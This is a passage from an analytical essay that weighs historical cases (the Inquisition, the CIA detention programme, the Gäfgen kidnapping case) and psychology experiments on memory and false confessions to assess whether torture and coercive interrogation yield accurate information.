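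Some of the confessions were absurd. Between 1628 and 1632, conversos in Madrid confessed under torture that they had whipped a statue of Christ and that it had spoken to them. The inquisitors never found the statue but convicted them anyway. One woman told her torturers that she would say she had done it if they wished, but that she had not. In 1539 and 1540, several trials in Alicante and Valencia collapsed after more than forty defendants withdrew confessions they had made after torture. An eighteenth-century Portuguese critic called the Inquisition a "factory" that turned real Christians into Jews. Historians still question much of its evidence about secret Judaism.

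Several prisoners in the Madrid case confessed to the same miracle, so agreement among people under torture can come from the interrogators rather than from the facts. Hassner's comparison with witnesses outside the torture chamber guards against this, but only if those witnesses had not picked up the same story from the court. Testimony about a supper at a named house, with a list of guests and dishes, is more believable than testimony that a statue talked. It is quite possible both that the Mexican network was real and that many people elsewhere confessed to a Judaism they had never practised.

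According to History News Network, the Inquisition used torture mainly to obtain confessions, not intelligence, although torture could also produce accusations against others. Evidence that the Inquisition got people to confess to past fasts therefore does not show that its methods would reveal where a man is hiding.

### Torture victims in Saddam Hussein's Iraq

The scribes who kept the Inquisition's records worked for the torturers. *How Torture Fails* (Einolf, 2022) instead uses the testimony of 57 people tortured under Saddam Hussein in Iraq. These witnesses could say whether they had been guilty and whether what they told the interrogators was true, which no interrogator's file records.

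They described three ways in which torture went wrong. Some people who had worked against the regime refused to confess or give any information. Innocent people made up confessions and information. Others who had worked against the regime told the truth, but the interrogators kept torturing them, so they began to invent things as well, which obscured the true information.

Most of the 57 said they had given no information. They knew that the regime relied on confessions, so talking would help convict them. They also knew that giving any information would bring more torture, which is the ratchet effect that Baliga and Ely's model predicts.

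Of the 31 who said they really had acted against the regime, however, 12 (39%) said they had given accurate information, which is too many to claim that torture never extracts the truth. The interrogators' difficulty was knowing which answers were true. If ten innocent prisoners had also invented something, for example, the interrogators would have had statements from 22 people, ten of whom had told them nothing true.

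The study is much better evidence of the ways torture fails than of how often it fails. The 39% could easily be too low, because people who betrayed their comrades may not want to tell a researcher, and the study could not include anyone the regime executed after a confession. The sample was also small, and there was no comparison group of prisoners questioned without torture, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 would have talked anyway.

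### Hidden weapons in the Philippines

The figure most favourable to torture's effectiveness comes from the Philippine War of 1899–1902, when US soldiers used a water torture they called the "water cure" on Filipino prisoners. Einolf, in *America in the Philippines, 1899-1902*, reports testimony to a Senate committee that about two-thirds of the prisoners tortured this way cooperated and revealed where weapons were hidden. Soldiers can easily check the location of a weapons cache by digging, so one would expect torture to work best for this kind of information.

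*Woodside, October 17, 1902*, a sworn statement by a former sergeant, shows what soldiers meant by success. In November 1900, at a town called Banate, Alonzo Woodside watched soldiers use the water cure on a man to learn about an insurgent company that was planning to massacre the garrison. Woodside swore that the information they got was true, that they could not have got it any other way, and that the man turned out to be a lieutenant in the company. He also said that prisoners refused to talk at other times but generally talked under the water cure, and that the soldiers found what they said reliable.

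Woodside was answering questions about his captain's conduct, and he praised the captain. He also described a priest who died on a night when the captain was trying to get secrets out of him. The post surgeon's certificate gave the cause of death as heart disease. Woodside had strong reasons to say that the method was necessary and effective.

The two-thirds figure rests on one witness's testimony, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining third had no weapons to reveal. Dismissing it completely would still be unreasonable, because a false confession cannot easily explain a rifle being dug up.

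### The Gestapo and its informers

According to Human Rights First's *5 myths about torture*, which presents Rejali's arguments, even the Gestapo got most of its information from public tips, informers and other agencies. It tortured the leaders of several national resistance movements, and most of them did not break, though people sometimes cite the Gestapo as proof that torture can destroy a resistance movement. Rejali says that it turned to torture as the war killed its experienced officers and left it with young men who had never learned police work.

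Rejali's main example is the hunt for the men who assassinated Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi ruler of occupied Bohemia and Moravia, in 1942. By Rejali's count, the Germans arrested, tortured and killed 7,545 people, including the inhabitants of two villages. Heinz Pannwitz, a career policeman who ran the Gestapo's anti-sabotage unit in Prague, thought this was stupid. He wanted to offer a reward and rely on the public instead, and received more than 1,000 tips. The break came when a member of the Czech resistance walked into Gestapo headquarters and betrayed the others. Nobody had tortured him, and he collected a large reward.

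The example is less clear-cut than Rejali suggests. The informer came forward during mass executions, so he may have acted out of fear as well as for money. His evidence then led the Gestapo to a family that had sheltered the assassins, and under torture the family's son revealed where the assassins were hiding. Because of the informer, the Gestapo were torturing someone who almost certainly knew the answer, which is when torture is most likely to obtain a true one.

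A member of Rejali's audience raised a different objection, that the Gestapo's methods had worked by its own standards, because it found the men it wanted and did not care about 7,000 innocent people. Rejali replied that Pannwitz's complaint was about waste. People under torture name neighbours they dislike, because they have to name somebody, and other people use the torturers to settle scores. Each false name takes up officers who could have been following a real lead. This is a good argument against torturing thousands of people, but a much weaker one when the police already have the right man.

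### An invented atomic secret

Japan's wartime military police, the Kempeitai, tortured prisoners for information. Yet one of their manuals, quoted by Rejali, calls torture the "clumsiest" method of gathering intelligence and warns that it lets the prisoner make a fool of the interrogator.

Marcus McDilda, an American fighter pilot, was shot down near Osaka on August 8, 1945, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Kempeitai tortured him to find out how many atomic bombs the Americans had. He said that he knew nothing about them, which was true. When an officer threatened to kill him, he made up an answer. He said that the United States had 100 bombs and would drop them within days on Tokyo and Kyoto, the only Japanese cities he knew by name. He also said that a lead shield inside the bomb kept "pluses and minuses" apart and melted as the bomb fell.

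McDilda's captors decided he was important and flew him to Tokyo, where a scientist quickly saw that he knew nothing about nuclear physics. McDilda told the scientist he had lied to stay alive. The lie probably saved him, because Japanese soldiers executed some fifty American prisoners in Osaka after the surrender.

We can't tell from one pilot's story how often prisoners lie under torture, and opponents of torture, like its defenders, select their cases. McDilda's lie was exposed only because someone in Tokyo knew enough physics to test it.

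### Rejali and Hassner on whether torture works

Rejali concludes that organised torture yields poor information, sweeps up many innocent people, and damages both the interrogators and the organisations they work for. Shortage of time makes all of this worse. In the talk, Rejali uses records of the CIA's Phoenix programme in Vietnam to estimate that between 20 and 78 innocent people were tortured for every real enemy. The range partly reflects how badly armies choose whom to arrest. Rejali accepts that war always fills prisons with the wrong people, but argues that torture adds to the problem, whereas ordinary questioning gives the innocent a chance to clear themselves.

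Police who use torture can also lose information that people would have volunteered. After the attempted bombings in London on July 21, 2005, the parents of one suspect saw his face in security footage and turned him in. Rejali doubts that they would have done so if they had expected the police to torture their son.

Rejali asks whether torture "works better" than other methods, and answers that social science has already settled the matter in favour of the other methods. Rejali does not claim that torture never works.

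In *6+1 Questions* (2022), an interview about the book, Hassner rejects this comparison, calling it spurious to say that torture works better or worse than the alternatives, because nobody has run the experiment. Hassner also disagrees with the flat claim that torture doesn't work, since it can obtain true information that prisoners would otherwise have withheld. But Hassner is no more optimistic than Rejali about what a modern government could achieve with it. *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a page of Hassner's summaries, describes the intelligence from US interrogational torture as sometimes useful, but often modest and often misleading.

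Hassner is right that the comparison remains unsettled. The hunt for Heydrich's killers is a single case in which the effects of informers and torture are hard to separate, and the Toledo figures compare people who were different to begin with. But an interrogator still has to answer Rejali's question. In the Mexican trials, which are among the best-documented cases of torture, other witnesses gave the names first.

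They also differ over how to argue against torture. Hassner advises opponents to stop claiming that it is ineffective and to say instead that it is wrong. Everything Is Horrible replies that governments justify torture by imagining an attack that they must stop within hours, and that the Inquisition's records are strong evidence that torture would not work in that case. An interrogator who needs nine months to get a prisoner to confirm what her neighbours have already said would be too slow to stop such an attack.

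## Official inquiries and court cases, including threats against the clock

Historians of torture can rarely compare what a prisoner said before interrogators used force with what he said afterwards. Investigators and judges have occasionally done so, because modern agencies date their cables and police officers have to testify.

The largest such inquiry is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Between 2009 and 2012, committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records about the 119 people the agency is known to have held. They found that the agency had used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 39 of them. These techniques included keeping prisoners awake for days and, in three cases, waterboarding, which CIA personnel compared to near-drowning in the agency's own records.

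### How the committee tested the CIA's successes

The CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that the best measure of the techniques was the plots they had foiled and the terrorists they had helped to catch. It said the information behind these successes had been "otherwise unavailable". The committee checked the 20 examples the agency had used most often and most prominently against the records. In some cases it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner said during or after the techniques. In the others, the CIA or another agency already had the information, or the prisoner had given it before the techniques began. The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects and that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation.

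Kurdish authorities captured Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative, in January 2004. In his first two days in CIA custody, before the agency used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on him, he gave enough information for 21 intelligence reports, at least 16 of them about al-Qaeda's base at Shkai in Pakistan. One officer said he "sang like a tweetie bird". The CIA then moved him to another site, stripped him and stood him against a wall for forty minutes. Interrogators found him "somewhat arrogant" and asked to use the techniques, and headquarters agreed the same day. A year later the agency cited his information about Shkai as evidence that the techniques worked. The CIA says the information he gave after they were used was more detailed and more useful. But one of the details it cites, a house for unmarried men where he had met a commander, was already in the earlier reports.

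Dates like these can refute a claim that force produced an answer by showing that the answer came first. They are much less useful for measuring what force achieved. The CIA usually started the techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived, so nobody knows what he would have told an ordinary questioner. The committee also found that seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence. The techniques may have failed on them, or they may have known nothing. The other 32 might have talked without the techniques.

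The records also contain many false answers. Several prisoners made things up during or after the techniques, including about the threats the CIA considered most urgent. CIA staff often judged that the best way to get information was to confront a prisoner with what the agency already knew.

The Senate Intelligence Committee interviewed nobody for its study. Its chairman, Dianne Feinstein, explains in the foreword that the CIA would not make its staff appear because a criminal investigation had put them in legal jeopardy. The committee relied instead on earlier testimony and on interviews by the CIA's Inspector General and the agency's oral history programme.

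### The CIA's reply and the dissenting senators

The CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) explains that the agency's June 2013 reply was to a draft, which the committee then revised, so the published study answers many of the agency's objections.

The CIA reviewed the same 20 examples and reached almost the opposite verdict. It found its claims consistently accurate in 11. In four it had used imprecise language or made errors that did not much affect the point, and in another four it had been imprecise on a single occasion. It accepted that it had mischaracterised the remaining case several times by saying that prisoners' information helped stop an attack on the US consulate in Karachi, when the information had only revealed a plot and led the consulate to take more precautions. The agency still maintained that all 20 cases supported its general claim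 that its interrogations had produced unique intelligence and saved lives.

It also objected that the committee had ignored the cumulative value of what prisoners said, given how little the CIA knew about al-Qaeda in September 2001. The objection is fair as a point about the programme, since hundreds of minor details can be worth more than one dramatic tip. But it is a weaker defence of the CIA's earlier claims, because the agency itself had chosen to measure success by the dramatic examples.

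Elsewhere in its reply, the CIA concedes that it gave the psychologists who devised the techniques a contract that called on them to evaluate how well the techniques worked. It now describes its claim that it could not have got the information any other way as sincere but "inherently speculative". Officers who saw the prisoners arrive had believed that milder methods would not work in time.

Much of the disagreement arises because the committee asked what the techniques had added, while the CIA mostly defended the value of everything it learned from the prisoners it held. The CIA therefore counted what it learned in Ghul's first two days in the programme's favour, while the committee counted it against the techniques, and both could be right.

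The committee voted 14 to 1 to begin the study, but Republican senators did not take part in it, and six of them dissented from the result. *Minority Views*, by Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, begins with that vote and the attorney general's decision a few months later to reopen the criminal inquiry. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they agreed with John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, that the study was a "prosecutor's brief". The television station KEYT quotes them as having "no doubt" that the detention programme saved lives.

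The complaint about bias has some force, since the authors were looking for mistakes and did not hear from the people who made the decisions. An interview might have explained why an officer valued a vague answer, but it could not have changed the date of a cable. The claim that the detention programme saved lives also covers any information prisoners gave without coercion.

### The Inspector General's review

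The CIA's Inspector General finished a review of the programme in May 2004, while it was still running. The review concluded that the interrogations had led to arrests and produced warnings of plots, but that it was harder to measure what the techniques themselves had contributed. It found no evidence that the plots were imminent. It also reported that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners more often than the agency had told the Justice Department they would.

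These findings support each side in part, but some of the evidence for success came from the officials whose programme was under review. They told the Inspector General that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, had helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri. The Senate Intelligence Committee points out that al-Marri had been arrested more than a year before Mohammed was captured. The Inspector General included the false claim in the review, and Justice Department lawyers drew on the review in 2005 when they judged the techniques legal. The CIA says it made this mistake only once. Even so, anyone who read both the review and the legal opinion could easily have taken them for two independent pieces of evidence that the programme worked.

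The Inspector General had also recommended a study of effectiveness. The CIA commissioned two, one internal and one external, but later admitted that it had never done a comprehensive analysis.

### The courier who led the CIA to bin Laden

The most famous disputed success for coercion is the search for Osama bin Laden, whom US forces killed in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011. The CIA found the house by tracking his courier, Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. Two days after the raid, the CIA's director told senators that the "tipoff" about the couriers had come from interviews with detainees.

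According to the committee, by 2002 the United States was already monitoring a phone number linked to Abu Ahmad, and prisoners held by other governments had described him as close to bin Laden. No CIA prisoner mentioned him until 2003. In *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014), the CIA answers that many people had known bin Laden before he went into hiding, and that only information from its own prisoners made Abu Ahmad stand out.

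| What a prisoner said about Abu Ahmad | The CIA's view | The committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Zubair al-Ha'ili, held by another government in 2002: he was one of a few close associates of bin Laden | Too vague to single him out | A real lead that owed nothing to the programme |
| Ammar al-Baluchi, after the techniques in 2003: he carried bin Laden's messages | The first to reveal a closely guarded secret | Al-Baluchi admitted inventing things under the techniques, and in 2004 denied that Abu Ahmad was a courier |
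| Ghul, before the techniques: he was always with bin Laden | Speculation | The most accurate information from any CIA prisoner |
| Ghul, after the techniques: he passed on a letter from bin Laden in late 2003 | More concrete than before | Nothing new of substance |
| Mohammed, after at least 183 applications of the waterboard: he was a minor figure who had left al-Qaeda | A lie that helped raise suspicion | A lie told to protect him |

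Al-Baluchi's statement is the CIA's best evidence that its interrogation techniques worked, because he made it after they were used on him and it was true. But he had already talked about Abu Ahmad while cooperating in Pakistani custody, so he might have said more without the techniques.

The last row counts Mohammed's lie as evidence that coercion works. No answer could count as a failure by that standard, because a true answer would also be taken as evidence that it works. The lie was useful only because other people had already told the CIA enough to recognise it.

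The CIA also gave Congress a chart of prisoners who had connected Abu Ahmad with bin Laden, nine of whom had undergone the techniques. According to the committee, five of the nine had given information about him before the techniques began. Three others gave answers that the CIA itself considered fabrications. The ninth, Abu Zubaydah, only speculated, three years after he was waterboarded.

The CIA argues that Abu Ahmad stopped using the phone number in 2002 and that nobody ever linked it to bin Laden's hiding places. But the agency acknowledged in October 2013 that it had recorded his voice on that number. In 2009, analysts compared those recordings with newer intercepts and concluded that they had probably found Abu Ahmad.

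The CIA most wanted bin Laden's location, and no prisoner gave it up. Officers wrote in early 2008 that it was "the final nugget that detainees hold on to". That May, headquarters advised following Abu Ahmad and detaining him only as a last resort, because questioning prisoners had produced nothing usable about where bin Laden was.

### Whether effectiveness is unknowable

When the study came out, Brennan repeated the position in the agency's reply. According to Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014), he told reporters that the cause-and-effect relationship between the techniques and later useful information was "unknowable". Bloche and the critics disagree on this same question. Bloche thinks that science cannot settle it, while the critics would rely on indirect evidence.

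The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Whether Ghul would have mentioned the letter without the techniques is probably unknowable, since nobody can question the same man twice from the same starting point. Brennan and Bloche are right about this, and the critics' comparison with geology doesn't help. The critics have the better argument on whether torture generally gets more truth than ordinary questioning. That question is about averages, and evidence about how stress affects memory, how often prisoners invent answers and what they say before anyone hurts them can make one answer more likely without settling it.

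The uncertainty also weakens the case for the programme. For years the CIA told officials that the techniques were necessary to get this intelligence, but it had no basis for that claim if nobody can know whether it was true.

### Al-Libi's false answer

The main facts are not in doubt in the case of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, the prisoner who said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons. He was captured in late 2001, and the United States sent him to Egypt for interrogation. In February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, warned that he was probably misleading his questioners, because he could give so few details. A year later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council as part of the argument for invading Iraq. Al-Libi withdrew it after he was returned to American custody, and the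 CIA recalled its reports in 2004, almost a year into the war.

The invasion would quite likely have happened anyway, since the government had several other arguments for it. But the case is a serious problem for anyone who judges interrogation by counting true and false answers, because one lie like al-Libi's could easily do more harm than dozens of true answers about safe houses do good. A physicist exposed Marcus McDilda's invented atomic secret when they met. Al-Libi's claim was much harder to test, and it supported what senior officials already suspected.

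### A kidnapper in Frankfurt

The best-documented threat against the clock was made in a German kidnapping case, which the European Court of Human Rights describes in detail in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). On September 27, 2002, Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an 11-year-old boy he knew into his Frankfurt flat and suffocated him. He then left the parents a note demanding one million euros for their son's return, and hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away.

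Police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom in the early hours of September 30 and arrested him that afternoon. They found half the money in his flat, along with a note about planning the crime. He first suggested that another kidnapper had the boy. After half an hour with a lawyer late that evening, he named two men and said they were keeping the boy in a hut by a lake.

The deputy chief of police, Wolfgang Daschner, believed that the boy, if alive, was in great danger from cold and hunger. He ordered the use of pain that evening and twice more the next morning. The officers running the investigation resisted and proposed to keep questioning Gäfgen and to bring him face to face with the boy's family. Daschner then turned to another detective, Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way to inflict intolerable pain. About ten minutes later, Gäfgen said where the body was.

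He later said that Ennigkeit had also hit him and threatened him with sexual abuse. The government denied this, and the German trial court found that only the threat of pain had been proved. Doctors recorded bruises but could not tell what had caused them.

Police found the body where Gäfgen had said it was. On the way back he confessed to a different detective, and he repeated the confession several times over the following months. The court excluded all these statements because of the threat but admitted the body and the tyre tracks police had found at the pond. At his trial, after the judges had told him that none of his earlier statements could be used against him, he confessed again. He received a life sentence.

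Daschner and Ennigkeit were also convicted, Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. Daschner was fined 10,800 euros and Ennigkeit 3,600 euros, but they had to pay only if they offended again. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat had been inhuman treatment, though not torture, and that Gäfgen's trial had still been fair.

A threat can therefore obtain a true, checkable fact very quickly from someone who knows it. Gäfgen had lied to the police for hours, so the timing is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But one case doesn't show that such threats usually work. The police already had overwhelming evidence against Gäfgen, and he had no comrades to protect and little prospect of going free whatever he said. Abu Faraj al-Libi, an al-Qaeda commander who underwent the techniques in 2005, had much more to protect, and he kept insisting that he had never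 heard of Abu Ahmad. We also can't tell whether Gäfgen would have talked to the boy's family, because Daschner didn't try that first.

### The ticking bomb and the record

The standard defence of torture, with its bomb about to go off, assumes five things:

- the prisoner is the right person;
- he knows where the bomb is;
- his answer can be checked quickly;
- no better method is available;
- there is still time to act on what he says.

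The Frankfurt police could be confident of the first two, and they could check the answer within hours. But their own senior investigators thought there was a better method, and the boy had already been dead for three days when Gäfgen was arrested. Daschner believed he was running out of time to save the boy and had no way of knowing it was too late.

The CIA's programme was much further from the imagined case. The agency admits that it wrongly seized Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen. Before it used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah, it told government lawyers that his interrogators were certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. The committee found this statement inaccurate. Some of the information the CIA wanted could not be checked for years.

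Abu Zubaydah's case also casts doubt on the claims that there was no better method and no time to lose. FBI agents who spoke Arabic questioned him first. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* (2014) says that in hospital he gave them information that the CIA later called "important" and "vital". In June 2002, CIA headquarters asked his interrogators to question him about Abu Ahmad, whose phone number was in his address book, but there is no record that anyone did so for another year. Instead, the CIA left him in isolation for 47 days without asking him anything, and then used the techniques almost continuously for 17 days. The CIA is unlikely to have waited nearly seven weeks to question him if it believed that an attack was imminent.

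Baliga and Ely's model implies that even if all five conditions held, a known deadline would help a calculating prisoner hold out. Officials also have to decide before they can be sure of any of the conditions. A rule that allowed torture only in a true emergency would in practice allow it whenever someone with authority was convinced there was one, as Daschner was.

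## Experiments and field studies of questioning

Nobody can know whether Hassan Ghul would have mentioned bin Laden's letter if the CIA had simply kept asking him questions. Psychologists who study questioning avoid this problem by treating groups of similar people differently and comparing the average results. They can also design experiments so that they know who is guilty, which interrogators seldom know. But they usually have to work with mild pressure and trivial offences.

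### Memory under stress

Interrogators want information that a prisoner remembers, so torture partly defeats its purpose if it damages memory. The most realistic experiments on this took place on survival courses that the US military runs to prepare personnel for capture. Trainees spend days evading pursuers and then enter a mock prison camp, where an instructor interrogates each of them alone for about half an hour. Instructors slap and punch those who don't comply. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues have measured higher levels of stress hormones in these trainees than in people skydiving for the first time.

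Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, tested whether trainees could recognise the person who had interrogated them. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025), 509 people took part. A day later, 30% of trainees picked the right person from a line-up after a high-stress interrogation, compared with 62% after a low-stress one. When they looked at photographs one at a time, 49% and 76% chose correctly. Trainees who were certain of their choice were right no more often than those who had doubts. Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) point out in *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* that everyone had gone 48 hours without food or sleep before the interrogations, so the gap might be different in people who had eaten and rested.

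*Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment with 861 trainees that tested how easily someone could plant false details in their memories. About an hour after interrogation, a researcher visited 85 of the trainees in their isolation cells with a photograph of a man who had not interrogated any of them. While each trainee looked at it, the researcher asked whether the interrogator had given the trainee food or a blanket, implying that this was the man. After their release, the trainees saw nine photographs, none of which showed a real interrogator, and they were free to answer that he was not there. Of the 85, 65 (76%) chose the man from the photograph. In a control group of 158, only 13 (8%) chose him, though another 71 picked somebody else who had not interrogated them.

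Written leading questions also worked. The researchers asked 372 trainees to describe the telephone in the interrogation room, which had no telephone, and 98% accepted that there had been one. When the researchers asked a control group neutrally whether there was a telephone, 10% said there was. The figures for a weapon were 27% and 3%. Some trainees may have just gone along with the wording of the form, and the researchers had no time to check whether they remembered a telephone.

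An interrogator who shows photographs can therefore put a face into a prisoner's memory and later get it back as information, even if the prisoner is trying to be honest. But the study doesn't show that stress made the trainees more suggestible, because it had no calm group to compare them with. In a laboratory experiment, Schmidt, Rosga and colleagues found that stress made people less suggestible (*Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, 2014).

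A bigger problem with applying the survival studies to torture is the timing of the stress. The trainees were under stress when they first saw the interrogator's face, and they tried to recall it after the interrogation was over. A prisoner under torture has usually learned the address or password while calm and has to recall it under stress.

Experts disagree about whether stress during an event, which the trainees experienced, improves memory of it. Marr and colleagues surveyed 37 researchers on eyewitness memory and 36 who study basic memory processes, and found that 32% of the eyewitness researchers thought it does, compared with 78% of the others. A later commentary, *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, finds that the evidence supports no strong conclusion on this point. But 86% of the eyewitness researchers and 92% of the others agreed that stress while someone is trying to remember,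 which is the prisoner's situation, makes remembering harder. Much of the evidence for this comes from simple material such as word lists, and few studies have tested eyewitnesses.

In *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015), the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara makes the fullest case that torture damages recall. Deliberate recall relies on the hippocampus, which helps to store and retrieve memories, and on the prefrontal cortex, which directs attention and the search. O'Mara argues that extreme stress, pain and lack of sleep impair both. A prisoner who has decided to tell the truth may then be unable to, or may unknowingly mix real memories with invented ones. The interrogator, who doesn't know the answer, can't tell which are real.

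Some of O'Mara's evidence comes from animals and from soldiers in training, and it may not apply to simple facts that someone knows well. Even calm people find it hard to recognise a stranger they saw for half an hour, as the 62% figure shows. Ana has typed her password every morning for two years. She could be frightened, exhausted and much worse than usual at remembering faces, and still know it. Magnus Gäfgen had no trouble recalling where he had hidden a body four days earlier. O'Mara's argument is most convincing for treatment such as a week without sleep, which is very different from ten minutes of threats.

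Damage to memory probably matters most when an interrogator wants a long and detailed account, such as who attended which meeting and in what order, and much less when the interrogator wants a single address. The CIA wanted a great deal of detailed information of the first kind.

### Signing a false confession

Experiments on false confessions use participants known to be innocent. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996), students worked at a computer after being warned not to press a particular key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. They had not pressed it, and at first they denied doing so. The experimenter asked them to sign a confession. In some sessions, someone in the room who was working for the researchers claimed to have seen them press the key.

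The share who signed was 48% without this false witness and 94% with one, according to Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, an update of the American Psychology-Law Society's scientific review of the subject. Some students also came to believe they had pressed the key. This is not very surprising, because it is easy to hit a key by accident while typing fast, and a witness's word is reasonable evidence that you did.

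Later experimenters made the offence harder to commit by accident. In one study that Kassin and colleagues describe, researchers edited video footage to show people apparently stealing from the bank in a gambling game. Everyone who saw the footage confessed, and most believed they were guilty. In another experiment, innocent students became more likely to confess when experimenters bluffed that the computer had recorded their keystrokes. The students seem to have reasoned that signing would do no harm because the record would soon clear them.

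US police may legally lie to suspects about evidence, and some innocent people have confessed to murder after such lies. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents in pools of blood. A detective falsely told him that his father had regained consciousness and named him as the attacker. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and it took 18 years to clear him.

### Guilty and innocent people under the same pressure

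A method that makes innocent people confess might still be worth using if it made far more guilty people confess, so researchers need to test it on guilty people too. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) asked pairs of students to solve logic problems, some together and some alone. One of each pair worked for the researchers. In half of the sessions, she asked the other student for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most broke the rules by helping. In the other sessions, she didn't ask for help.

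An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then accused each of them of sharing answers. He said the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession. With some students he used minimisation, playing down the offence and offering sympathy and excuses. He offered others a deal. If they signed, they would only have to come back for another session without credit, but if they refused, he would call in the professor, who would deal with it as he saw fit. Some students got both tactics and some got neither.

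| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

Each tactic increased confessions among both guilty and innocent students. Used together, they raised the confession rate by 41 percentage points among the guilty and 37 among the innocent. The best-known American interrogation manual had maintained that its methods persuade the guilty without compelling the innocent, but Russano and colleagues note that it offered no data.

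How far an investigator can trust a confession also depends on what fraction of the suspects the police bring in are guilty. If this fraction is g, and a fraction T of the guilty and F of the innocent confess, then the share of confessions that are true is gT / (gT + (1−g)F). The rates above give the following figures.

| Suspects who are guilty | No tactic | Deal | Minimisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
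| 80% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 84% | 82% | 67% |
| 20% | 66% | 56% | 53% | 34% |

How much the two tactics help depends on how many suspects are guilty. If 80 of 100 are guilty, using both tactics produces about 70 true confessions instead of 37, and about nine in ten confessions are still true. If only 20 are guilty, it produces 17 true confessions instead of 9, but false confessions rise from about 5 to 34, so most people who confess are innocent. Rejali estimated that the Phoenix programme in Vietnam had at least 20 innocent victims for every real enemy. At that ratio, 28% of confessions would be true without the tactics and only 9% with them.

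The extra confessions are even weaker evidence of guilt than these averages suggest. With 50 guilty suspects and 50 innocent ones, the two tactics together add about 20 true confessions and 18 false ones. A confession made only because of the tactics therefore barely raises the odds that the suspect is guilty.

These figures are rough, because each group had about 37 students and the 6% represents only about two people. The researchers also found no statistically reliable difference between the tactics' effects on guilty and innocent students. A larger study could easily find a somewhat bigger or smaller difference.

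The results for minimisation also suggest a risk in friendly questioning. The experimenter was sympathetic when he used minimisation, and 18% of the innocent students who got this tactic alone confessed, compared with 6% of those who got neither tactic. Innocent students, but not guilty ones, also said they felt more pressure when he was sympathetic. He suggested that signing was in their interest, so they had reason to think he would treat them better if they confessed. Rapport-based questioning may also produce false confessions unless it avoids that suggestion.

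### One night without sleep

Interrogations often go on late into the night. *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) tested how one night without sleep affects 88 students. The researchers repeatedly warned the students that pressing the Escape key would destroy data. About a week after the first session, half of the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake there. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a statement saying that the student had pressed the key during the first session, and asked them to type their name underneath.

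At the first request, 18% of the rested students signed, compared with 50% of those who had stayed awake. After a second request, the totals were 39% and 68%. All but two students passed a test of whether they were reading and understanding the material, so the tired students were not just failing to read the statement. The effect was larger among students who had tended to give quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles in an earlier test.

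Frenda and colleagues did not test guilty people, so sleep loss might increase true confessions as well. They also left it unclear what would happen to anyone who signed. The review *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* calls the experimental findings preliminary, though it cites a second experiment with similar results. The CIA kept some prisoners awake for up to a week, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to measure how that affects the rate of false statements.

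Police records also link long interrogations to false confessions. Most US interrogations last between half an hour and two hours. In a set of 125 proven false confessions, the interrogations of known length averaged about 16 hours. Kassin and colleagues treat long detention as one of the main causes of false confessions, and isolation and exhaustion probably do wear people down. But part of the difference may arise because police keep questioning an innocent suspect who keeps denying the crime, while a guilty one can end the interrogation early by telling the truth. Innocent suspects would then face longer interrogations even if length had no effect on whether they confessed.

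### From mild pressure to torture

Most of these students faced nothing worse than an annoyed professor or some lost data. They could also leave, and Russano and colleagues stopped two sessions because the student wanted to go. The percentages therefore don't measure how many people would give in to pain. They could also be higher than the rates in police questioning, because students risk far less by signing than a murder suspect who could spend decades in prison. Russano and her colleagues accept that real confession rates might well be lower, but argue that the same psychological processes are involved.

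They are probably right about the processes. If signing brings relief whether or not the statement is true, then making denial more unpleasant gives innocent people a reason to sign too. Fear of prison does not always stop them, even when the stakes are very high. Kassin and colleagues report that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the US National Registry of Exonerations had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. These are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they don't show what proportion of all confessions are false.

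The effect of heavier pressure is harder to predict. In the cheating experiment, 87% of guilty students confessed when the experimenter used both tactics, so heavier pressure could have added at most 13 percentage points among the guilty but as many as 57 among the innocent. A committed member of al-Qaeda would be much less likely than a student to confess when simply asked, which leaves far more room for pressure to change his answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that torture mostly adds false confessions.

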